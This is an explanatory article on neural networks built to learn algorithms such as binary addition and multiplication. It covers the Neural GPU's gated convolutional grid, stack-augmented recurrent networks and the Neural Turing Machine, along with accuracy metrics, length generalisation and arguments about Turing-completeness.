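# Neural GPUs and Other Networks Designed to Learn Algorithms: How They Work, What They Cost and Where They Fail

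## What it means for a network to learn an algorithm

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that turns any input of a given kind into the right output, whatever the input's size. Most people learn one at school for long addition. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training the program on examples instead of writing instructions for it. Since at least the late 1980s, researchers have trained networks on small cases of a procedure, such as short sums, in the hope that the networks will carry out the procedure on inputs of any size.

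Ordinary networks tend to do badly at learning algorithms, so several groups have designed networks to do it. The best-known early design is the Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). It writes the whole input into a grid of numbers and updates every cell at once with the same learned rule. Other designs add a memory that can grow, repeat one block of computation as many times as the problem requires, or pass messages between the nodes of a graph.

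### Weights, training and the common building blocks

A network's adjustable numbers are its weights. In the simplest design, a feed-forward network, the input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the result to the next layer.

Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a batch of examples, and calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with another batch, often hundreds of thousands of times.

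A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time, applying the same weights at each step. Its only record of the symbols it has read is a list of numbers called its state. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the state to keep and how much to overwrite, so it can retain information for many steps.

A convolution slides one small set of weights along the input and computes, at each position, a weighted sum of that position and its close neighbours. In attention, the network scores every position for its relevance to the current one, converts the scores to proportions that add up to one, and uses them to average the contents of all positions. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, stacks layers of attention and small feed-forward networks.

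### Addition, and what a training set leaves open

To add 358 and 267 by hand, a person starts at the right, adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1. In the next column, 5, 6 and the carry make 12, so the person writes 2 and carries 1. In the last column, 3, 2 and the carry make 6, which gives 625. Each column involves two digits and a carry that is either 0 or 1, so the method consists of 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 column cases and an instruction to move one column to the left. It gives a definite answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has ever written down.

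A training set contains finitely many sums, and in practice short ones. There are a million ways to pair two numbers of up to three digits and 10⁴⁰ ways to pair two numbers of up to twenty, so even at modest lengths the examples are a tiny sample. They also don't determine which rule produced them. Solar-Lezama's course notes, *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), give the example factorial(6) = 720. An enormous number of functions return 720 for the input 6, including one that returns 720 for every input. Similarly, a network that adds numbers of up to three digits correctly but drops every carry in longer sums fits every possible example of up to three digits.

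More examples of the same length do not necessarily help. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes a small transformer whose training data included every two-digit sum. Those sums contain all 200 column cases, so the model's failure on three-digit sums was not due to a missing fact about digits.

### Why the amount of work has to grow

Part of the difficulty comes from the network's design, before any training starts. A feed-forward network has a fixed number of input places and performs a fixed number of multiplications. Schoolbook multiplication of two three-digit numbers takes 9 digit products, and for two hundred-digit numbers it takes 10,000. However large the designer makes the network, some inputs will need more operations than it performs. Addition takes fewer operations, but a long enough sum still has more digits than the network has input places.

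Convolutions can slide over an input of any length, so the total work grows with the input, but a fixed stack of them can move information only a limited distance. If each layer combines only neighboring positions, information travels one place per layer. In 99999999999 + 1, the leading digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the two inputs, eleven places away, so ten layers are not enough. Attention can move information that far in one step, but a standard transformer still has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence, each depending on the one before.

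Recurrent networks take one step per symbol, so their work grows in proportion to the length of the input. That is enough for addition if the two numbers arrive column by column, because the state then has to hold only the carry. If one number arrives after the other, the state has to hold the whole first number, which a state of fixed size cannot do once the number is long enough. Multiplication is harder still, and Kaiser and Sutskever chose it as a test partly because nobody knows a method for it whose work grows only in proportion to the length. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) compares designs by the number of operations they perform on an input of length n, which is on the order of n for a recurrent network and n² for a Neural GPU.

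The remedy is to let the number of steps depend on the size of the input. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a multiplier that uses the same 321 weights at every length but takes 8 steps on 8-bit numbers and 4,106 steps on 4,096-bit numbers. It was trained only on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and it multiplied correctly in every test up to 4,096 bits.

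Extra steps make training harder, because gradient descent has to work backwards through all of them. Price and colleagues note that such a network could in principle run for a huge number of steps, enough for problems far harder than multiplication, but that training at that depth would almost certainly fail. The designer therefore wants enough steps for the procedure but not many more.

### Two ways to count a right answer

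Papers report accuracy in two ways. Digit accuracy is the share of output symbols that are right, and whole-answer accuracy is the share of test cases in which every symbol is right. If each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of n digits is right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per digit, a 10-digit answer is right about 90% of the time, a 100-digit answer about 37% and a 400-digit answer about 1.8%. To get 99% of 400-digit answers right, the network can get only about one digit in 40,000 wrong.

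Real errors are seldom independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. A digit accuracy of 99% on 400-digit answers means four wrong digits per answer on average. If every answer has exactly four, no answer is right. If all the errors fall in one answer out of a hundred, 99% of answers are right. Digit accuracy is the same in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal for a procedure such as addition, where an answer with even a few wrong digits is wrong.

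Kaiser and Sutskever measure accuracy on whole answers, as do Price and colleagues, who count a single wrong digit in a 100-digit number as an error. Other work measures accuracy on single symbols. In *NCPU* (2026), a study of networks that compute on a grid of cells, small adders get at least 98% of bits right on numbers of up to 8 bits, somewhat longer than those they were trained on. If errors are independent, an adder that gets 98% of bits right gets a whole 8-bit answer right only about 85% of the time.

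### Three standards of success

The choice of test inputs also matters. Machine learning researchers usually test on random inputs of the same lengths as in training. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) write the expected loss as L(θ) = E[ℓ(z, θ)], where θ represents the weights, z a randomly drawn example, ℓ the loss on that example and E the average over all draws. Training lowers the average loss on a sample. If the sample is large enough, the average loss is normally also low on test cases from the same source. Rare inputs barely affect that average, because they are as rare in the test as in the training set.

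Length generalisation is a harder standard, which requires the network to be right on random inputs longer than any in its training set. Guarantees about average error don't apply here, because the test inputs no longer come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Many networks fail on lengths just outside those they were trained on. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) cites small transformers that learned sums of up to seven digits and failed at eight, and others that learned one-digit and three-digit sums and failed at two. In Kaiser and Sutskever's tests, an LSTM with attention trained on binary numbers of up to 20 bits added 20-bit numbers perfectly, but got 73% of 25-bit sums right and no 100-bit sums. Their Neural GPU, trained on the same lengths, made no errors in any test up to 2,000 bits.

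The format of the input numbers also affects the result. In the experiments of *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), input formats that expose the structure of the digits helped models on sums one or two digits longer than in training. With most of these formats, models still failed on most sums three or four digits longer.

Exactness is the strictest requirement: the network must give the right output on every input of every length. The computer scientist Dana Angluin gave the idea its standard form in 1988, under the name exact learning. For tasks with one right answer per input, György and colleagues replace the average loss with the worst loss, L*(θ) = sup ℓ(x, θ), where the supremum is over all possible inputs x. A network that gets even one input wrong does not meet the requirement. They concede that nobody can demand this of speech or image recognition, where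 only data define the right answer. Arithmetic is different because its rules fix the right answer in advance.

A network can do very well on long random inputs and still get other inputs wrong. Price and colleagues found Neural GPUs that multiplied random decimal numbers of up to 100 digits almost without error but could get 2 × 2 wrong when each 2 had a long row of zeros in front of it. Random sampling would almost never produce such a pair.

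For small inputs, a tester can try every case. In *NCPU*, eleven of thirteen 4-bit adders were right on all 256 possible pairs, and two 8-bit adders failed on 7 and 6 of their 65,536 pairs. A random test of a few hundred pairs would probably have missed those failures. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical, because two 20-bit numbers already allow more than a trillion pairs. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) studied simple machines that read and write on an unbounded grid. They proved that no algorithm can take any two such machines and return an input length such that, if the machines agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs. Showing that a machine is right at every length therefore generally takes a proof about that particular machine.

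There is some disagreement about how much a small error rate matters. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a model with 95% accuracy on addition has not "basically learned it", since a child who understands addition does not sometimes answer 5 to 2 + 2. That seems too strong if the errors are scattered slips, which people also make in long sums, but it is fair if the errors begin at a particular length, because the network is then following some other rule.

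### Learning programs from examples before the Neural GPU

In 1967, before networks were designed to learn algorithms, E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can identify every computable function from input-output pairs alone, even with an endless supply of them. As Papazov and colleagues point out, the theorem concerns the whole class of computable functions and does not rule out learning a particular one, such as addition.

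Early systems worked with symbols and wrote ordinary program code. EXAMPLE, which Shaw et al. (1975) describe in *Inferring LISP Programs from Examples*, produced certain recursive programs, which call themselves on smaller parts of the input, from a single input and its output. THESYS, which Summers presented in *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples*, first worked out a computation for each example, then looked for the conditions that separate the cases and a recurrence that connects them. Solar-Lezama judges the method important but brittle. He also distinguishes programming by example, where the user supplies only inputs and outputs, from programming by demonstration, where the user also supplies a trace of how each output was produced. The trace narrows the choice of rules considerably. For example, the factorial rule is much easier to infer from 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2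 × 1 than from 720. Interest rose again in the 1990s, faded, and returned with FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column from a few examples.

In an early neural network study, *Learning Simple Arithmetic Procedures*, Cottrell and Tsung (1989) trained small recurrent networks to add numbers in base 4, column by column. At each step of training they supplied the correct action, which was to write a digit, note a carry, move to the next column, or stop. There are 4,096 such sums with numbers of up to three digits. A network trained on 8% of them from the start got stuck, but one trained on 1%, with the set then doubled three times, learned to handle the rest well. It missed 10% of 100 longer sums, and under 1% after some training on longer sums. Cottrell and Tsung concluded that it had learned the task and needed only small refinements. That conclusion was premature by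 the standard of exactness, but they did find that the network kept track of the carry, because the main direction of variation in its state separated the moments just after a carry from the others.

The modern work dates from 2014. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained LSTMs to read short computer programs character by character and write their output. With a new curriculum, which set when harder examples entered training, an LSTM added two 9-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. If that figure counts digits, about nine in ten sums were entirely correct.

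Recurrent networks can in principle simulate any procedure if they are wired properly, but Graves, Wayne and Danihelka observed in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) that this is not always simple in practice. They gave the network a separate memory to read and write, and it learned to copy and sort from examples. In 2015 other groups tried stacks, queues and grids of LSTMs. Price and colleagues noted in 2016 that most of these designs had succeeded only on procedures whose number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. The only exception they knew of was the Neural GPU.

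## How a Neural GPU works

Kaiser and Sutskever designed the Neural GPU to avoid two weaknesses of the Neural Turing Machine, the 2014 network with a separate memory. The Neural Turing Machine performs one long sequence of operations, which makes it hard to train, and it uses its entire memory at every step. A Neural GPU changes all of its numbers at once, so it needs fewer steps. It is named after the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that applies one operation to many numbers at the same time.

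### The grid

Unlike an ordinary recurrent network, a Neural GPU takes in the whole input before the first step. Its state is a grid of shape [w, n, m], where w is a fixed width, n is the length of the input and m is how many numbers each cell holds. Kaiser and Sutskever used w = 4 and m = 24. Two 20-bit numbers with an operator sign between them make an input of 41 symbols, so the state has 4 × 41 × 24 = 3,936 numbers.

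The embedding is a learned table with a row of m numbers for each symbol: 0, 1, the operator sign and a padding symbol for empty places. The network copies the row for the k-th input symbol into the k-th cell of the grid's first column. The remaining cells start at 0, which leaves three of the four columns free as working space.

The input lists the two numbers one after the other, in binary, with the lowest bit first. If the bits arrived in pairs, one from each number, a machine with a fixed number of states could add them, and Dana Angluin published a method for learning such machines in 1987. Kaiser and Sutskever chose the harder layout because such machines can compute few interesting functions and can't multiply even when the bits arrive in pairs.

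### The gated update

The rule that changes the grid is a convolutional gated recurrent unit, or CGRU. It consists of three equations:

u = σ(U′ ∗ s + B′)

r = σ(U″ ∗ s + B″)

CGRU(s) = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B)

Here s is the grid, U, U′ and U″ are banks of weights, and B, B′ and B″ are lists of constants. Training sets both the weights and the constants. The sign ∗ stands for convolution and ⊙ for multiplication number by number. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1.

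Each convolution covers a block of 3 × 3 cells. To produce one number in one cell, it takes the 24 numbers from that cell and from each of its eight neighbours, multiplies each of these 216 numbers by its own weight and adds up the results. Cells beyond the edge of the grid count as 0.

The third equation mixes the old grid with a candidate for the new one. Where the update gate u is 1, the old number stays, and where it is 0, the candidate replaces it. The reset gate r multiplies the old numbers before the convolution adds them up, so a number whose reset value is 0 doesn't affect the candidate. At every update, the network recomputes both gates separately for each number in each cell, so some numbers can stay fixed while others change.

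Such a rule can, for example, move a row of bits one place to the left. Suppose one of the 24 numbers in each cell stores a bit, as +1 for a 1, −1 for a 0 and 0 for an empty place. Let its update gate be 0 and its reset gate be 1, and let its new value depend only on the same number in the next cell to the right, with a weight of 3. The new value is then tanh(3 × the right-hand neighbour's old value), so a +1 arrives as 0.995. The tanh also corrects small errors, since a value that has slipped to 0.9 arrives as 0.991, and this lets a network of continuous numbers behave almost like a digital circuit over hundreds of steps.

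Keeping a value unchanged is harder, because the plain σ never quite reaches 1. An update gate of 0.99 loses 1% of the old value at each update, so only 0.99⁸², or 44%, would remain after the 82 updates the network makes on two 20-bit numbers. Kaiser and Sutskever stretch the gate to 1.2σ(x) − 0.1 and cut it off at 0 and 1, so it equals exactly 1 once x passes about 2.4. They report that this helped slightly.

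The 82 updates come from two layers, each with its own weights, which the network applies in turn for n steps:

sₜ₊₁ = CGRU₂(CGRU₁(sₜ)), for t = 0 to n − 1

The weights are the same at every step, so the network can run on an input of any length. After the last step, the network multiplies each cell of the first column by an output matrix to get a score for every symbol at that position. The symbol with the highest score at position k becomes the k-th symbol of the answer. In training, the scores are converted to probabilities, and the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right symbol.

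### Adding 5 and 14

In binary with the lowest bit first, 5 is 1010 and 14 is 0111. The input for 5 + 14 is 1 0 1 0 + 0 1 1 1, which is nine symbols long, and the network makes 18 updates. The answer, 19, is 1 1 0 0 1, which has to appear in the first five cells, with padding in the other four.

Each bit of the 14 starts five cells to the right of the matching bit of the 5, so the numbers have to be lined up before the carries can travel. Nobody programs these stages into a Neural GPU, and a trained one may work differently, but a rule of the form a Neural GPU uses is easy to write by hand. In one such rule, the 5 stays still while the 14 moves left one cell per update, as in the example above. After five updates, the matching bits are in the same columns.

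*Binary addition and multiplication in cellular space* gives a rule for binary addition in which each cell holds a sum bit and a carry bit. The first update adds the two bits in each column. In each later update, every cell adds its sum bit to the carry bit of the cell on its left. The low bit of the result becomes the new sum bit, and the high bit becomes the new carry bit.

| Update | Sum bits, cells 1 to 5 | Carry bits, cells 1 to 5 |
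|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 7 | 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 8 | 1 1 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 |

The sum is complete after eight updates. Adding two d-bit numbers takes d + 1 shifts, one addition and at most d rounds of carrying, or 2d + 2 updates, and a Neural GPU makes 4d + 2. The sketch leaves out the signal that stops the shift at the right moment, which would use some of the spare numbers in each cell and perhaps some of the spare updates.

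Pictures of trained networks show data moving through the grid. In Kaiser and Sutskever's video of a network writing its input twice, part of the state visibly moves along at each step. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, plotted the state of a trained network as it multiplied two random 50-digit binary numbers. In the original Neural GPU, the update gate can only keep a number in its own cell. Their version adds diagonal gates, which split the numbers in each cell into three parts, copy one part from the left neighbour and one from the right, and keep the third in place. The plots show slanting patterns that follow the direction of the gates.

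### Counting the weights

A Neural GPU with two layers and m = 24 has 31,440 parameters, which Kaiser and Sutskever give as "about 30k". A bank of weights for a 3 × 3 convolution has one weight for every combination of the 9 cells, the m numbers read from each cell and the m numbers written, or 9 × 24 × 24 = 5,184 weights. Each layer needs three banks, one for the candidate and one for each of the two gates, so two layers have 31,104 weights. The constants add 144, and the embedding and the output matrix add 96 each.

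*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) lists the Neural GPU with 10,368 parameters, which is too few, and Papazov and colleagues repeat the number in their 2026 paper. It matches 2 × 5,184, one bank per layer, which leaves out the weights of both gates. The undercount understates the size advantage of their own network for binary multiplication, which has 5,280 weights, about half of 10,368 but only about a sixth of the true count.

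The number of weights in the banks grows with the square of m but does not depend on n or the width w. A network with m = 128 has 884,736 of them. Increasing w therefore enlarges the state with fewer weights than increasing m does. A single column with m = 96 holds as many numbers as four columns with m = 24, but its banks have 165,888 weights instead of 31,104, even though they are only three cells long. Kaiser and Sutskever say that the one-column network can represent every function the four-column one can, and they trained one with m = 64 that multiplied 2,000-bit numbers. Freivalds and Liepins also found the extra columns unnecessary. They used one column with m = 96 and a single layer applied n times.

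### A cellular automaton with learned rules

A cellular automaton is a regular grid of cells, each in one of a few possible states. All cells update at the same time, and the same fixed rule determines each cell's new state from the states around it. Spitznagel and Keuper's review *A New Kind of Network?* (2026) traces the idea to John von Neumann and others in the 1940s.

Sorting bits is a simple example. In each round, every 1 directly to the left of a 0 swaps places with it. These pairs never overlap, so all the swaps can happen at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. The row 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 becomes 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1, then 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1, and after three more rounds 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1. Sorting n bits takes at most n − 1 rounds.

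A Neural GPU has the form of a cellular automaton, except that its cells hold continuous numbers and it has gates, as Kaiser and Sutskever point out. Continuous numbers allow training by gradient descent, which needs quantities it can change by small amounts, and the gates let the error signal travel back through many steps without fading. Trying out discrete rules instead soon becomes hopeless, because even for cells with two states and a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, Spitznagel and Keuper count 2⁵¹² possible rules. The term "neural cellular automaton" became common only after 2020, for networks that add a learned change to each cell instead of using gates to mix its old and new values.

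Each update in a Neural GPU is local, which limits how fast information can travel. In one update, a number can move one cell, and it can influence a cell two away because the reset gate of the cell in between depends on it. With two layers and n steps, a number can therefore move up to 2n cells, enough to cross the grid and come back. The edges of the grid also affect what the network can compute. In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) considered a Neural GPU whose grid closes into a ring and so has no edges. If all the input symbols are identical, all cells in the ring hold the same numbers as each other at every step, and these numbers don't depend on the input's length. The network therefore can't tell whether that length is even or odd.

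The likeness also explains why a Neural GPU can multiply. School multiplication of two n-bit numbers needs n² bit products, too many for one unit to finish in n steps, but a row of n cells can share them. Lang (2003), in *Bit-serial arithmetic*, describes a multiplier with n cells that finishes in 2n steps. Number the cells and the steps from 0. At step t, cell p multiplies bit p of each number by bit t of the other, which gives two products, or only one when p = t. Cells with p greater than t wait. Each cell adds its products to up to three bits left over from the step before, so the total is at most 5 and fits into three bits. The lowest bit moves to the previous cell or, from cell 0, out of the row as the next bit of the answer. The middle bit stays where it is, and the highest moves to the next cell.

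For 3 × 3, both numbers are 11 in binary and there are two cells.

| Step | Cell 0 adds | Cell 1 adds | Bit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one product: 1 | nothing | 1 |
| 1 | two products: 2 | one product: 1 | 0 |
| 2 | its own carry and the bit from cell 1: 2 | nothing | 0 |
| 3 | its own carry: 1 | nothing | 1 |

The answer, lowest bit first, is 1 0 0 1, or 9. Bit t of each number has to reach every cell at the same moment, so this design is not quite a cellular automaton. Atrubin's 1962 method avoids this problem because each cell exchanges data only with its neighbours. The two numbers enter one bit at a time, and the bits of the product come out at the same rate. Kaiser and Sutskever cite this method as evidence that a machine like theirs can multiply in a number of steps proportional to n. *Programmable Parallel Arithmetic in Cellular Automata Using a Particle Model* describes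 an automaton that uses one rule to add, subtract and multiply, and to evaluate nested combinations of these operations, in time proportional to the number of input bits.

These constructions prove that suitable rules exist. Whether gradient descent finds one from examples is a separate matter, which only experiments can settle.

### The 2015 results

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, with 10,000 random examples for each length. They compared it with an LSTM with attention, which had about 200,000 weights, and with Joulin and Mikolov's recurrent network from the same year, which uses a stack as external memory. The table shows how often each network got the whole answer right.

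| Task | Bits per number | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition | 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition | 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition | 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition | 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication | 20 | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication | 25 | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication | 200 | 100% | not tested | 0% |
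| Multiplication | 2,000 | 100% | not tested | 0% |

The tests stopped a little above 2,000 bits because of software limits. The LSTM could not fit the multiplication examples it trained on. The Neural GPU's multiplication result was remarkable for its time because the model made no errors on inputs a hundred times longer than those in training. The 321-weight multiplier of 2026 has since gone further.

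Kaiser and Sutskever trained the LSTM with the same techniques as the Neural GPU but ran the stack network with its published code, which makes that comparison less even. They ran the stack network 729 times with different seeds and reported the best run. The Neural GPU results are also the best of 729 runs, and only a few of those runs reached 2,000 bits. The perfect scores come from tests on random inputs. Price and colleagues later found that trained Neural GPUs often fail on sums with long carry chains, which random inputs seldom contain.

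The same design learned four simpler tasks: copying a sequence, reversing it, writing it out twice, and counting, which meant sorting the bits so that all the 0s come first. After training on sequences of up to 41 symbols, Kaiser and Sutskever found no error at any length they tried, up to 4,001. All four tasks mostly involve moving symbols to the right places, which suits a network that passes data from cell to cell. To reverse a sequence of length n, for example, the first symbol must travel n − 1 cells, and the network can move it up to 2n cells.

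Some models trained on 100 examples per length instead of 10,000 still added 200-bit numbers well, but none learned multiplication. Decimal numbers were harder than binary ones. With m increased to 128, the network learned every task in decimal except long multiplication. Price and colleagues achieved that a year later with a curriculum that started from binary.

### Is a Neural GPU a universal computer?

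Kaiser and Sutskever call their network Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. A Turing machine has a finite set of states and reads and writes on an unlimited tape. Kaiser and Sutskever base this claim on the network's similarity to cellular automata, some of which are Turing-complete.

Pérez and colleagues object to the argument because the proofs for cellular automata assume an unlimited number of cells. In a Neural GPU, the number of cells is proportional to the length of the input. A user can add padding to get more cells, but has to decide how much before the computation starts, and no general method can predict how much memory a computation will need. A network that always stops after n steps, as the 2015 design does, also cannot reproduce computations that take far longer.

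They also prove Turing-completeness under different assumptions. Their Neural GPU may run for any number of steps, uses piecewise-linear functions in place of tanh and σ, and stores its numbers as fractions of unlimited precision. In the proof, the grid imitates a recurrent network, which Siegelmann and Sontag had shown to be Turing-complete in the 1990s. The grid is a single row of cells. At step t, cell t combines its input symbol with the value of the cell to its left, just as a recurrent network combines the next symbol with its state. Once the whole input has been read, the last cell holds the recurrent network's state and keeps updating it for as long as the computation requires.

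The rest of the argument depends on packing a memory of any size into a few numbers. Siegelmann and Sontag store a string of bits as a fraction in base 4, writing the digit 3 for a 1 and the digit 1 for a 0. The string 100110 becomes

x = 3/4 + 1/4² + 1/4³ + 3/4⁴ + 3/4⁵ + 1/4⁶

To read the first bit, the network computes 4x − 2 and limits the result to the range 0 to 1. The result is 1 if the first digit is 3, because x is then at least 3/4, and 0 if the first digit is 1, because x is then less than 1/2. Adding a bit at the front takes one division by 4 and one addition, and removing it takes one subtraction and one multiplication by 4. The fraction therefore works as a stack, and two stacks can represent a tape, with one holding the part to the left of the machine's position and the other the part to the right.

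So the long part of the computation takes place in the digits of a few numbers in one cell, and the proof doesn't use the grid's ability to work in parallel. Each stored bit takes two binary digits, so an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, can hold a stack of about twelve bits. The proof still shows that the gates and a convolution two cells long are enough for Turing-completeness in principle. Pérez and colleagues also show that a network with a convolution one cell long, which never combines a cell with its neighbours, is not Turing-complete, however many numbers each cell holds.

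Papazov and colleagues argue the opposite in their 2025 paper. They list Neural GPUs among designs that "lack computational universality" and say that most of these designs can express only procedures whose memory grows in proportion to the input. They put the version with unlimited precision in a separate group, where computation time explodes because the numbers keep getting longer, and argue that this rules out training by gradient descent. In their milder 2026 paper, they list the Neural GPU with unlimited precision among the universal designs, but note that such results concern what a network can express and do not show that it can learn to do the same.

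A Neural GPU has limited memory. With w = 4, m = 24 and 32 bits per number, its state holds 4 × 24 × 32 = 3,072 bits for each input symbol, so for an input of a given length the grid has finitely many possible states. If the network runs long enough, it must return to an earlier state. It then repeats itself, and extra steps don't help.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different machines. Pérez and colleagues describe an ideal network that no one can build, while the finite-precision objection holds for any Neural GPU that runs on a real computer. The objection hardly matters for arithmetic, because a product has at most as many bits as its two factors together and Atrubin's method needs only a fixed amount of memory per cell.

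Other simple functions have outputs too long for the grid, which is only as long as the input. If x is a 20-bit number, for example, 2ˣ can have more than a million binary digits. The length of that answer is easy to work out beforehand, so padding the input with about a million blanks would solve the problem. When the length is hard to work out beforehand, the network needs a memory that can grow while it runs.

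## Networks with an external memory

A network with an external memory has two parts. A controller, usually a small recurrent network, reads the input, and the memory, such as a stack or a tape, holds the data. At each step the controller receives a fixed amount of data from the memory, and its weights don't depend on how many cells the memory has, so a user can add cells after training. Das, Giles and Sun joined a recurrent network to a stack in 1992.

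Ordinary memory doesn't suit gradient descent, because a machine either writes to a cell or does not. The usual solution is to carry out every possible action at once, each in a proportion that training adjusts.

### A stack with soft moves

A stack is a pile in which only the top is accessible. A push puts a new item on top, and a pop removes the top item and exposes the one below. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, let the controller compute three proportions from its state hₜ: p for push, q for pop and k for no change. The proportions add up to one. If sₜ[0] is the top of the stack after step t and sₜ[i] is the cell i places below it, the update is

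sₜ[0] = p σ(Dhₜ) + q sₜ₋₁[1] + k sₜ₋₁[0]

sₜ[i] = p sₜ₋₁[i − 1] + q sₜ₋₁[i + 1] + k sₜ₋₁[i], for i ≥ 1

The new item is σ(Dhₜ), where D is a list of learned weights. When p = 1 every item moves down one place, when q = 1 every item moves up one place, and when k = 1 nothing changes. At the next step the controller receives the top two cells and the next input symbol. A network can have several stacks, each with its own proportions p, q and k.

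Joulin and Mikolov trained the network to predict the next symbol in patterns such as aaabbb, where n copies of one letter are followed by n copies of another. They switched off the controller's recurrent connections, so the stacks were the network's only memory. They trained it with n below 20 and tested it with n up to 60. A network with ten stacks predicted this pattern correctly at every length tested, while a plain recurrent network was correct only at lengths seen in training.

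On a harder pattern, n a's and m b's followed by n + m c's, the stack network was right at 43% of lengths. When Joulin and Mikolov rounded the proportions at test time, so that each stack made a single move per step, it was right at every length. The stack network also learned binary addition, although some runs overfitted. In one successful run, one stack recorded the stage of the calculation, others held the two numbers, and another held the carry.

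### Reversing a string, exactly and with blur

A stack reverses a string by pushing every symbol and then popping them all. For example, to reverse 1 0 0, the stack stores a 1 as +1, a 0 as −1 and an empty cell as 0. The network reads the top before each pop and outputs 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. In the blurred version below, each step gives 99% of the weight to the correct move and 1% to "no change".

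| Move | Exact stack, top first | Blurred stack, top first |
|---|---|---|
| Push 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.990, 0, 0 |
| Push 0 | −1, 1, 0 | −0.980, 0.980, 0 |
| Push 0, then answer 0 | −1, −1, 1 | −1.000, −0.960, 0.970 |
| Pop, then answer 0 | −1, 1, 0 | −0.961, 0.951, 0.010 |
| Pop, then answer 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.932, 0.019, 0.000 |

Both versions give 0 0 1, but the last value read has already fallen from 1 to 0.932. Because the update is a weighted average, a blurred cell holds the average of what it would hold if each move independently took effect 99% of the time and did nothing otherwise. The first symbol is on top for the last answer only if its own push took effect and equal numbers of later pushes and pops did too. Its share of the last value read is 95% for a string of 3 symbols, 70% for 20, 52% for 40, 31% for 100 and about 13% for 500. The rest is a mixture of other symbols and empty cells.

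As long as the share is above one half, the right symbol outweighs everything else and the answer is correct for every string. With these proportions, this holds up to length 43. A network trained on strings of up to 40 symbols could therefore get every training example right and still fail on somewhat longer strings. Rounding the moves removes the problem, provided that the right move always has the largest proportion.

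### The Neural Turing Machine

The Neural Turing Machine has a memory of N cells, each a list of numbers, and one or more heads that read and write. A head has a weighting w, a list of N proportions that add up to one, and it acts on every cell in proportion to its weight. Reading returns the weighted average of the cells:

r = Σᵢ w(i) M(i)

Writing first erases and then adds:

M(i) ← M(i) ⊙ (1 − w(i) e) + w(i) a

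Here e is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the cell's contents to erase, and a is the new content. If w is 1 at one cell and 0 elsewhere, the network reads or writes only that cell, as an ordinary computer does. Because every read and write touches the whole memory, each step takes more computation as the memory grows.

The controller sets the weighting in four stages:

1. It produces a key, a list as long as a cell, and compares the key with every cell. The weight of cell i is proportional to exp(β K(i)), where K(i) measures the similarity and β controls how strongly the best match dominates.
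2. A gate g mixes this result with the head's previous weighting. With g = 0 the head ignores the key and stays where it was.
3. Three further proportions move the weighting one cell back, leave it in place or move it one cell forward.
4. The head raises each weight to a power γ ≥ 1 and rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

The last stage counters the blur from the third. In an example from Graves and colleagues, shift proportions of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 spread a weighting at a single cell over three cells. With γ = 2 the weights become 0.015, 0.970 and 0.015, and with γ = 3 the middle cell has 99.6% of the weight. Without this correction, the blur would grow with every step.

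Finding a cell by its content suits searching for stored data, and moving by position suits arithmetic, where a variable can have any value but still needs a fixed place. Copying uses both. The network that Graves and colleagues examined wrote each item to the next cell, jumped back to the start by content, and then read the cells in order. They trained it on sequences of up to 20 items, and it copied sequences of up to 50 with very few mistakes. At 120 items it wrongly repeated one item, so every later item came out one place late. Most of the output was correct but shifted, which sharply lowers both digit accuracy and whole-answer accuracy. The network could not copy sequences longer than 128 items because the memory had only 128 cells, after which the head wrapped around and overwrote earlier items.

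In a related task, the network had to copy a sequence a given number of times, up to ten in training. It continued copying beyond ten repetitions but failed to track the count, and emitted the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues suspect the cause was the input format, which encoded the number of repetitions as the value of a single number.

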